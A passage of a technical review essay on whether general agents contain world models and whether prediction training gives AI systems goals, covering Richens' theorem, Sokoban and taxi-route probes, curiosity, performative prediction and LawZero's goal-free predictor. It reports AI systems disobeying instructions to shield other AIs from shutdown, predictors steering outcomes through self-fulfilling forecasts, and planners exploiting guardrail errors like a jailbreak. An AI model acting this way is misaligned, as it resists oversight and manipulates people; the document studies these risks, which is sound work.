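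|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5), the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 51 (25 searches) and at most 0.05 at a depth of 201 (100 searches). Each search involves two sub-goals, clicking the button on the search form and getting the specified result, and the first click adds one more, so ten searches make a goal of depth 21.

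Even an agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best policy at depth 201 reveals the probability to within 0.1. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If a payment fails 1% of the time, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 1 percentage point, so the agent could treat failure as impossible.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. For example, an agent trying to reach a list of flights on the next page has to know which button is most likely to lead there, but not whether the chance is 20% or 90%. In the extreme case where all the buttons have the same chance of leading to any given page, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so we can't infer anything about them from the agent's choices.

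The main theorem also doesn't cover an agent with a single fixed task, such as the macro that replays a recorded booking. This is true even if the task is long, because the proof depends on how an agent's choices change with its goal. The theorem is consistent with the finding that GRPO made terminal agents more successful without noticeably improving their predictions. Those agents were far from reliable on long tasks of many kinds, and the researchers measured how well they predicted the exact text of the output, much of which makes no difference to any goal.

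### What the recovered model does and does not establish

Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's guarantee useless here. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

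However, these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its data and planned with them. The procedure recovered this model without direct access to it, which is good evidence that one can infer an agent's model from its choices. But the experiment doesn't test whether an agent trained only on rewards learns a model.

A more basic objection concerns what it means to have a model. If an enormous table listed the best first action for every goal and history, the procedure would recover the transition probabilities from it, although the table never simulates anything. Richens and colleagues accept this point. They prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent "knows".

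The result is still stronger than some older arguments of this kind. Leonard Savage's theorem in decision theory shows that one can describe a consistent chooser as having beliefs and preferences, but the beliefs need not be true. One could even assign beliefs to an agent that acts at random. Under the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, a policy qualifies as a model of its environment even if it takes the same action in every state. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities, within a known error.

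They conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, meaning one that avoids the difficulty of learning how the world works. This seems right under their assumptions. They also say that this conclusion motivates designs with an explicit world model, but that inference is weaker. Under the theorem, a general agent must have learned a world model however it was trained, so an agent trained by imitation or on rewards would also contain one if it became general enough. Experiments are needed to find out whether a prediction objective produces such an agent with less data or computation.

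### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose partly at random and rarely see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below 1/2. An agent with a higher failure rate could meet the standard by tossing a coin on every either-or question, so nothing could be learned from its choices. Below 1/2, the error still shrinks to zero as goals get longer, but the bound is looser than for agents that choose consistently.

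Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough for an agent that always makes the same choice. One can ask whether it would rather aim for a run of successes or a run of failures. With the search button, the chance of one failure is 0.3, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.34, and the chance of four is 0.24. A perfect agent therefore prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes. From these two answers, one can tell that the probability of success is between 0.68 and 0.72.

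The extension to hidden states is less convincing as an account of real agents. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In that case, the agent makes one informed choice at the start, then moves at random until it has been in the right place often enough. This is optimal because the goals have no time limit. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without ever knowing that it has.

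Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations rather than to states. If all states look alike, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about them. On the booking site, the traveller's goal concerns a hidden state, a reserved seat in the airline's database. But if the reward in training depends only on whether a confirmation page appears, the agent has to learn what leads to that page, not necessarily what reserves a seat.

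### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

Direct evidence that reward alone can produce predictions comes from the game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, and the player has to think ahead. The theorem doesn't cover this game, because a player who has trapped a box can't return to earlier states.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC to play Sokoban using model-free RL, without a separate world model or search procedure. The network has a memory laid out like the board, which it updates several times before each move. After a billion steps of training, the best version solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for I2A, an agent designed to simulate possible futures.

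The network also behaved like a planner. It trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. It received no new information during these steps, so it must have used the extra time to compute. A replication, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. With more training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones.

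Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside such a network. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to answer two questions about each square of the board:

- Will the agent step onto this square later, and from which direction?
- Will the agent push a box off this square later, and in which direction?

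The probes were far more accurate when applied to the network's memory than to the board, so the network had computed much of the answer before the agent moved. The probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The plans also became more accurate while the agent stood still.

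Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent would normally take the short one. They changed the network's memory so that it represented the short route as unused and the long route as the way to start. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made random edits of similar size:

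| Layer edited | Agent's route, plan edit | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route, plan edit | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effect of random edits varied widely, but edits to the plan worked much more often than random ones in every layer. The network therefore uses the plan to choose its moves, which the theorem could not establish for agents in general. The network's ability to benefit from extra thinking time also developed alongside these plans during training.

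### How the network works out where a push leads

The probes show that the network predicts its own future moves. A world model, in the sense used here, must also represent what a given move would do. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found part of such a model in the network's weights.

The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each the size of the board. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right. The weights between channels copy this activity to the next square in that direction, where the push would take the box, extending the box's route. Walls add negative numbers, which stop routes from passing through them. The negative numbers also spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another can take its place. The network extends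 routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 of these route channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. When they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

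This is strong evidence that training on rewards can teach a network to predict consequences even when it isn't trained to predict them. But this is easy to learn in Sokoban, because the rules are simple and deterministic. The network's memory also has the same layout as the board, so one small set of weights can represent a push anywhere. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man. They consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

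### A map of Manhattan learned from turns

Imitation can be tested in the same way. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gives the start, the destination and a list of turns such as "north, north, east". Each model learns to predict the next turn, so it copies actions and never receives the new location as an observation. But to predict only possible turns, it has to keep track of where the earlier ones led.

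Nearly 100% of the models' predicted turns were legal. Vafa and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence of a map. They give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes end at the same intersection with the same destination, a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. If the routes end at different intersections, it should find continuations that are possible from only one. The models did poorly, and the street map that the researchers reconstructed from their routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models also performed far worse when the researchers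 forced them to take detours. Results like these seem to support Sutton's claim that systems trained to imitate have no world model.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion by examining the internal activity of the most accurate of these models, which had learned from random walks. They could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activity so that the network represented the taxi as next to its destination. The network then chose the turn that would lead to the destination in at least one case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

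Another experiment directly tested whether the network represents the consequences of turns. The researchers inserted the code for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's code grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. So the network represents places almost perfectly and the results of turns somewhat less well, although it learned both only by copying turns.

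Its failures had another cause, interference between intersection codes. The network stores 4,516 intersections in a small part of its memory, so their codes overlap. On unfamiliar trips, the signal for the current position weakens, and the code for a wrong intersection can take over. The network may then choose an illegal turn, one that exists at the wrong intersection but not at the real one. Training trips started 9 moves from the destination, while test trips typically started 32 moves away. The model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of these longer trips, and on 25.6% of trips with forced detours. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

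Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the test of continuations. The network represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, during long continuations. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* had already addressed this problem in 2025 by limiting its version of the taxi test to trips that don't require planning further ahead than those in training, so that errors are more likely to come from the map.

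Vafa and colleagues were right that the taxi model is unreliable, which matters to a passenger whatever the cause. But its errors come mostly from how it uses its map, rather than from the map itself. The model also learned from random walks, which include many turns an efficient driver would never take, so a model trained on expert routes might learn a less complete map.

### Good predictions without the underlying law

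A model can also predict observations accurately without learning the mechanism that produces them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later study by Vafa and others, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, and the transformer predicted their paths very accurately. But when the researchers adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, the formula that best matched its predictions made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this to the difference between Kepler, who described the shape of orbits, and Newton, who explained them.

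The orbit model's failure is relevant to agents, even though the model takes no actions as input and so isn't a world model as defined here. A model that has learned only the shape of orbits would have no basis for predicting what happens when a spacecraft fires its engine, because the new path depends on the forces. Training on the results of varied actions would make this shortcut less useful. In the same study, models that had come closer to the true laws also did better when trained for new tasks that depend on those laws.

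### Why a world model does not imply a goal

Richens and colleagues relate their theorem to two familiar problems. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a world model and a policy. Their procedure recovers the world model from a policy and its goals. Each requires two of the three to find the third, so a world model alone determines neither a goal nor a policy.

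Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that is competent at many long goals must have a world model, but a system can have a world model without having goals.

The taxi network has both a map and an internal compass, which represents the direction of the destination and makes the network more likely to take turns that lead there. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

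## Whether prediction alone can produce goals

Training an agent to predict the results of its actions might give it a goal, even though a world model does not contain one. The agent can reduce its prediction error by forecasting more accurately or by choosing actions whose results are easy to forecast. If it learned to do the latter, it would prefer predictable actions even though nobody had specified that preference.

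### Two ways to lower the same loss

Suppose an agent takes action *a* with probability π(a), and the environment returns observation *o* with probability p(o | a). The agent's forecast is q(o | a). Leaving out the state to keep the formula short, the expected prediction loss is

L = Σₐ π(a) Σₒ p(o | a) · (−log q(o | a))

The model's weights affect L through both q and π, so its gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest, has two terms:

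∇L = E[−∇log q(o | a)] + E[(−log q(o | a)) ∇log π(a)]

Here E is the average over the agent's actions and the observations that follow. We can call the left-hand term the prediction term and the right-hand term the choice term. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the prediction term makes forecasts more accurate, and the choice term makes an action less likely if its results are harder to predict than those of the alternatives.

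Suppose that on the booking site, "Help" always opens the same page, while "Search" returns either flights or a timeout message with equal probability. The agent has already learned this, so its forecasts cannot improve and the prediction term is zero. Its loss is 0 after "Help" and log 2, or about 0.69, after "Search". If it clicks each button half the time, its average loss is about 0.35.

The agent can't lower this loss by forecasting better, but it can by clicking "Help" more often. If a single weight sets the log-odds of clicking "Search", the choice term for that weight is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.69, or about 0.17. One training step with a learning rate of 1 would lower the probability of "Search" from 50% to 45.7%. Further steps would take it towards zero, so the agent would end up always opening the help page, which it would predict perfectly.

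Ordinary training leaves out the choice term. In pre-training and imitation, the actions are already recorded, so the model cannot make its targets easier to predict by acting differently. ECHO, which adds prediction of terminal output to GRPO, uses the agent's own commands, but its prediction loss treats them as fixed text and only raises the probability of the output that followed. A prediction update can still change which commands the agent chooses, because the same weights predict output and choose commands, but the loss does not steer this change towards commands with predictable results.

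Developers could bring the choice term back by using RL to reward an agent for sessions it predicted well. They could also do it less obviously, by training several agents and keeping the one with the lowest prediction error on its own sessions.

### Curiosity

Reversing the sign of the choice term gives an agent that seeks surprises. Researchers call this curiosity, and use the prediction error as a reward. Suppose the booking site also has a seat map that always looks the same but that the agent has never opened:

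| Click | Result | Loss at first | Loss after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Always the same, familiar | 0 | 0 |
| Seat map | Always the same, unfamiliar | 2.30 | 0 |
| Search | Flights or a timeout, equally likely | 0.69 | 0.69 |

An agent that avoids prediction error would keep clicking "Help", whose result it can already predict, and have little reason to learn about the seat map. A curious agent, which seeks out prediction error, would open the seat map until it could predict the page. It would then click "Search" over and over, because the result is random and practice wouldn't make it more predictable. This failure is known as the noisy-television problem, after an imagined agent that keeps watching static because it can't predict what comes next.

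Deepak Pathak and colleagues developed a well-known form of curiosity in 2017. Their agent predicts a compressed version of the next image and is rewarded for its prediction error. It learns the compression by inferring which action it took between two successive images. Leaves moving in the wind don't help with that task, so the compressed version tends to omit them. With no other reward, an agent learned to get through more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

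In 2018, Yuri Burda, Pathak and others trained agents on curiosity alone, with no outside reward, in 54 environments, mostly games. The agents often made progress, and in Mario they reached 11 levels. Games suit curiosity because new scenery usually lies further on and dying sends the player back to a familiar start. But when the researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel, the agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly. Pathak's compression doesn't solve this, because the agent's own action changes the picture.

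One remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error, so that predicting a coin flip soon earns no reward. Another is random network distillation, in which the agent predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network that takes the current observation as input. The output is always the same for a given observation, so the agent can learn to predict it, and the reward shrinks as it does.

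Work on language models has often rewarded something slightly different, which is novelty in the text they write. In 2024, Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues rewarded a model for finding new kinds of prompts that make another model misbehave. A 2025 method called CDE gives a model a bonus for correct answers to which it assigned low probability. Agents that use a terminal would be vulnerable to the noisy-television problem, because a curious agent could earn reward indefinitely by printing random numbers. Shrivastava and colleagues found that ECHO's loss on terminal output levelled off at 0.05 to 0.10 per token, which they attribute to details that vary unpredictably, such as file names and byte counts.

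Curious agents are goal-directed in the sense used here, because their choices change as they learn what to expect. But prediction alone doesn't produce this goal. A developer has to use prediction error as a reward, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to pursue that reward.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, keeps the choice term with its original sign. In this theory, living things reduce the difference between predicted and actual sensations both by correcting their predictions through perception and by changing their sensations through action.

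Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, apply the theory to language models. They argue that these models already have most of what it requires. A language model learns to predict its input, and its output affects the world when people publish it, carry out its plans, feed it into other software or adopt its ideas. What was missing in 2023, in their view, was a fast way for models to observe these effects, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year. They expected this loop to close in three ways, from loosest to tightest:

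- Text written by one model ends up on the internet, and developers train the next model on it.
- Developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users.
- A model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' replies.

They predict that letting language models observe the effects of their own actions would make the models more agentic without anyone intending it, because the models would learn to change the world to match their predictions. They also expect the models to become more self-aware, like a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and finds themselves on the screens by waving a hand. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

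The two-term gradient shows a gap in this argument. Suppose a chatbot tells users that flights are cheapest on Tuesdays, users repeat this on travel forums, and developers train the next model on the forums. The new model will predict such posts more accurately, but the loss gives the old model's weights no credit for making the posts more common, so training contains only the prediction term. Active inference assumes that a system chooses actions to reduce its prediction error, which is what is in question for language models.

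A weaker effect remains, because a habit that leads people to write text matching it is more likely to survive in the next model than a habit that has no effect on that model's training data. This resembles natural selection more than planning, and it works slowly if each step requires a new generation of models. Kulveit and colleagues add the condition that successive models must be similar enough to identify with one another.

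### The dark room

A living thing that only wanted to avoid surprise would look for a dark, silent room and stay there, which is the same behaviour as clicking "Help" forever. Philosophers and neuroscientists have long raised this objection to active inference. Karl Friston, who developed the theory, replied with two colleagues in 2012 that an animal's body leads it to expect food, warmth and company, so staying in a dark room would soon become very surprising.

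This works because some of the animal's expectations are fixed. A person whose temperature falls to 35 °C can't reduce the error by learning to expect 35 °C, so they can reduce it only by getting warm. Suppose the booking agent has a fixed expectation of seeing a confirmation page with probability 0.98. Its surprise is 0.02 if the page appears and 3.9 if it doesn't, so it books the ticket. If its fixed expectation were an empty basket, it would cancel, even with the same world model.

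A fixed expectation P(o) therefore has the same effect as a reward of log P(o). Friston's reply explains why animals leave dark rooms, but it also means their goals come from their fixed expectations rather than from prediction. Evolution presumably supplied these expectations in animals. A language model would need another source, such as training that rewards particular answers. Later versions of active inference also assign value to actions that reduce uncertainty, a form of curiosity.

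### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers. Suppose a travel site publishes the probability that a flight will sell out today. If the forecast is below 50%, few people hurry to buy and the flight sells out 30% of the time. Otherwise, people rush to buy and it sells out 95% of the time. Forecasts of 30% and 95% are both accurate, but the 95% forecast has a lower average log loss (0.20 versus 0.61). A forecaster that accounted for its own influence when minimizing loss would announce 95% and cause the rush.

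Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem its standard mathematical form in 2020 and named it performative prediction. They call a forecast performatively stable if retraining on the results it produced leaves it unchanged. In this example, both 30% and 95% are stable. A forecaster that starts at 40% would observe sell-outs 30% of the time and settle there, while one that starts at 60% would settle at 95%. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after accounting for its effect on the outcome, and only the 95% forecast meets this definition. Repeated retraining uses only the prediction term, so it can reach a stable forecast without favouring the one that is easiest to get right.

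David Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that selection can restore the incentive. In one of their tests, an agent can take a larger reward now or improve the reward at the next step. They trained agents to maximize only the immediate reward, which gave them no reason to improve the next one. But when they added population-based training, which selects agents by repeatedly copying those with the best results and dropping the worst, agents could learn to give up the larger immediate reward to improve the next one.

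The researchers call this a hidden incentive. They reduced it by moving agents between environments so that each agent rarely benefited from its own earlier actions. In the flight example, if a company tested several forecasters on its site and kept the one with the lowest error, it would tend to keep one that announces 95%.

### ECHO's collapse into predictable output

The ECHO experiments may include a real case of an agent making its world more predictable. Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values for the weight λ of the prediction loss. Values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked well, but at 0.1 the agents stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, training could collapse into sessions whose terminal output was easy to predict but no longer useful. This looks like a dark room, but the researchers describe the collapse in a single sentence and didn't test its cause.

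Interference between the two losses is the more likely explanation. At 0.2, the prediction loss has four times the weight it has at 0.05, and it changes the same network that chooses the commands. The researchers also cap the size of the gradient. If the gradient reaches this cap, a larger contribution from prediction reduces the contribution from reward. A policy damaged in this way may repeat trivial commands, which produce predictable output.

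Such an agent would also struggle to recover. GRPO provides no learning signal from a task when every attempt fails, and if the agent also predicts the terminal's output almost perfectly, the prediction loss hardly changes the weights either. The agent can therefore get stuck in predictable behaviour even if nothing in training favoured that behaviour.

The researchers' reward-free run supports this explanation, because the agent didn't collapse when it trained on prediction alone. On new tasks similar to its training tasks, its success rate rose by up to 3.8 percentage points without any filtering of its sessions. If the prediction loss by itself favoured dull commands, removing the reward should have made the problem worse. But the run lasted only 100 steps, and on harder tasks, filtering out invalid commands might have hidden an early collapse.

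The standard warnings about badly formatted commands also help to separate the two explanations. As the model memorised these warnings, its loss on them fell from about 5.6 per token to less than 0.05, so the probability it gave a typical token rose from 0.4% to more than 95%. Whenever the loss included warnings, an agent that wanted predictable results could have broken the format on purpose. The researchers don't report agents doing this.

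A direct test would keep λ at 0.2 but have the agent predict terminal output from another agent's sessions. The agent's own commands could not make that output easier to predict, so if training still collapsed, interference would be the cause. Researchers could also add the choice term deliberately and check whether training collapses in the same way.

### LawZero's case for a predictor without goals

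LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, wants to build a system that understands agents and the consequences of actions without having goals itself. Its formal argument, published in July 2026 as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues), traces hidden goals to two sources. Models that imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and models trained on people's approval learn to influence people.

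In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in April 2026, Bengio gave the example of AI systems that disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as a strategy for earning reward, but easy to explain as something a person would do for others like them.

The proposed predictor answers questions of the form "How probable is *y*, given *x*?", where *x* and *y* are statements in ordinary language. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad prior and a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest because it does not depend on what would happen if someone heard it. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor. Their main conditions are:

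- The data distinguish facts from claims. A measurement or a proven theorem counts as a fact. A page from the Flat Earth Society counts only as evidence that someone made a claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true.
- No part of training rewards or selects a predictor because of the effects its answers have or might have. This also rules out choosing between saved versions according to their errors after release.
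- The predictor treats the release of an answer as an intervention, like the do(a) in the example of the prize and the frog. It learns to forecast what an answer would cause, but this forecast does not affect training through the answer itself.
- Any choice outside the predictor, such as whether to release an answer, follows explicit rules that people can audit.

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) states the training conditions more simply. The AI should have no two-way interaction with the world during training, and training should not favour answers for being expected to reduce future errors.

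In terms of the gradient, LawZero keeps the prediction term and tries to remove every form of the choice term. One design that the researchers suggest splits the objective in two:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Q is the predictor and D is the dataset. Q_past covers beliefs that explain the data, and Q_future covers forecasts. The stop-gradient operator sg lets the forecasts use those beliefs but prevents forecast errors from changing the beliefs. The researchers have not yet shown that this design satisfies the formal version of their condition.

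For the flight that might sell out, the predictor would estimate what happens after each possible announcement. The surrounding software would then look for announcements that remain accurate once people have heard them. It would still have to choose between 30% and 95%, but by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the announcement that causes less harm.

### Steering with accurate forecasts

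An example in the paper shows that a predictor can be accurate and still have a goal. A number moves one step left or right at a time. The system publishes a probability that the next step will be to the right. Any probability it publishes between 25% and 75% becomes the true one, so every forecast in that range is correct.

A predictor could forecast 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. The number would drift to 10 and stay near it, and each forecast would still be perfectly calibrated. The predictor's average loss would be 0.56, lower than the 0.69 of one that always forecasts 50%. A choice term would therefore favour strong pushes, but it would not favour 10 over any other number.

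Bengio and colleagues use symmetry to exclude this kind of steering. Nothing in the data distinguishes left from right here, so swapping the two should leave the predictor unchanged, a property they call consequence-invariance. The probabilities it gives for a step to the right at 5 and at −5 must then add up to 100%. The steering predictor gives 75% in both places, so it fails. They require consequence-invariance of the training process rather than of each predictor during training, because an untrained network would break the symmetry by accident.

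The researchers acknowledge that the condition has limits. A predictor that steers the number towards 0 satisfies the condition, because 0 is its own mirror image. More generally, the protection depends on how many symmetries the real world has and whether the predictor's questions can express them. Most outcomes that people care about have no exact mirror image. The researchers leave this problem open and say the condition is also difficult to test from a system's answers.

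### How rare a dangerous predictor would be

Even if training never rewards a harmful goal, it could still produce one by accident. LawZero argues that harmful predictors are extremely rare and that nothing in training favors them. The predictor also serves as a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. For example, if the predicted chance of harm is 1% when the system stays silent and 2% when it answers, the log-odds rise by 0.70, so a limit of 0.5 would block the answer. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate such risks many times, in a coordinated way.

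The main theorem compares predictors with similar losses:

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the theorem shows only that the probability is at most 1, which is true of any probability. The theorem assumes that C is finite, and nobody can calculate R or C for a real system.

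The researchers illustrate R with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose serious harm requires 100 wrong judgements in conversations with each of 100 users, and 1% of predictors make any given error. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio makes a similar calculation for Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a game requires a hundred such moves, a random player wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

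The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that errors are independent. A neural network applies the same weights to every conversation, so one mistaken rule, such as "gradual changes in mood are harmless", could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors had learned this rule, R would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only an illustration. In their more detailed argument, they also allow that harmful errors may lie in a common direction, which could remove the protection. But without that assumption, the claim that R is tiny needs evidence from real networks, and the paper reports no experiments.

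They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Sampling such networks is also difficult because a random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one.

The researchers also offer a simpler result that doesn't rely on the assumption about C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, so it becomes safe if a guardrail based on the exact posterior would be safe. That guardrail's safety is a separate assumption. A thousand answers may together pose an unacceptable risk even if the risk from each is acceptable, and the posterior can't account for a danger that the data don't reveal.

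### Where the conditions are hard to keep

The ban on selection after release would be hard to follow in practice, because people normally judge forecasters by whether their forecasts come true. A company that replaced a poor forecaster with a better one on this basis would violate the ban, and the tests by Krueger and colleagues show why that matters.

Goals might also enter through later training runs. LawZero allows the results of earlier predictions to enter the next dataset as ordinary observations. Each run would still leave out the choice term, but together the runs would form the loosest of the loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The July paper analyses a single predictor trained on fixed data, so its theorem does not cover a series of runs like this.

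Critics also doubt that a system can learn causes without acting. Records of other people's experiments help a lot, but the prize-and-frog example shows that watching others can lead to wrong forecasts about one's own actions. Bengio and colleagues partly accept this and suggest creating small situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, then adding the results to the training data. So even a predictor without goals may need some records of the effects of its own answers.

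A predictor might also contain information that its answers leave out. The researchers reduce this risk by having it explain its answers in ordinary-language statements and estimate the probability of each one. They accept that the network's internal activity could still contain beliefs that these statements don't express.

Most of the agents described so far do not meet LawZero's conditions. ECHO interacts with a terminal, and its GRPO loss rewards commands for their results. Its prediction loss leaves out the choice term, but the reward still makes the agent pursue outcomes. Bengio and colleagues say training the predictor through interaction and feedback on results would bring back the pressure they want to exclude.

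### Building an agent on the predictor

LawZero does not want to do without agents. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio proposed to obtain one by asking the predictor questions about actions, such as how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Suppose the traveller wants a ticket to Lisbon, and the predictor gives these answers:

| Action | Achieves the goal | Causes harm |
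|---|---|---|
| Buy a non-refundable ticket now | 95% | 10% |
| Reserve the fare and ask the traveller to confirm | 85% | 1% |
| Do nothing | 0% | 0% |

With a 5% limit on harm, the system reserves the fare. This is planning with a learned model, and the resulting agent is as goal-directed as any other planner. Its goal is in the question put to the predictor, where people can read and change it. The predictor itself has no preference about whether the fare is reserved.

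Like other planners, this agent could exploit errors in its model by finding actions whose harm the predictor underestimates. Bengio compared this to a jailbreak, in which a capable policy finds inputs that its guardrail misjudges. He would use one network as both policy and guardrail and train it to estimate its own uncertainty, so that the policy does not over-optimise where the guardrail is unreliable. This depends on the network detecting its own errors, although Bengio said the mathematical guarantee doesn't formally require it.

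He also said the agent would have the same kind of guarantee as the predictor, with an extremely small chance of achieving any harmful goal that a randomly initialised network could not achieve. The July paper explicitly excludes agents built on the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as current research.

Computing power is another obstacle. Bengio thinks a guardrail could be smaller than the model it checks because it specialises in assessing harm, but he expects a competitive agent to need about as much computation as the leading models. LawZero can't afford that much, so it plans to start by fine-tuning existing models or training small ones, and to test whether they become more honest without losing capability. Models that begin as ordinary language models will not meet all of the theorem's conditions, because the full design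 requires training from the start on data that separate claims from facts.

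## Whether such agents are more goal-directed or only more capable

Many of the agents described so far completed more tasks after learning to predict consequences. That makes them more capable but not necessarily more goal-directed, because an agent can also complete more tasks by acquiring better habits. Suppose two booking agents each buy the right ticket in 90% of their attempts. One clicks "Standard fare" because it expects the click to produce a ticket that includes a bag, and the other because that click was usually rewarded in training. They behave identically as long as the traveller wants a bag. To tell them apart, researchers have to change how desirable an outcome is and see whether the agents' choices change.

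### Making an outcome worthless

Psychologists developed this test for animals and call it outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes a harsher method, which pairs the food with an injection of lithium chloride, a drug that makes the rat ill. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything. Otherwise, the rat could learn from experience that pressing was no longer worthwhile. A rat that now presses less must therefore have connected the lever with the food, and the food with its new value.

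Rats often press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training, according to *Predictive representations* (2024). The usual interpretation is that long practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. This is harder to show in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people through very long training.

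A small example shows what differs inside an agent. Suppose the booking site gives each customer a choice of two unlabelled offers. Offer A always turns out to be a hotel voucher worth €20, and Offer B a meal voucher worth €10. A habit-like agent stores one number per action, Q(a), and picks the action with the highest number. A model-using agent stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and picks the action with the highest

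Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o* and u(o) is the current worth of an outcome. Now someone tells both agents that the hotel has closed:

| | Offer A, before | Offer B, before | Offer A, after | Offer B, after | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | A |
| Model of outcomes | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | B |

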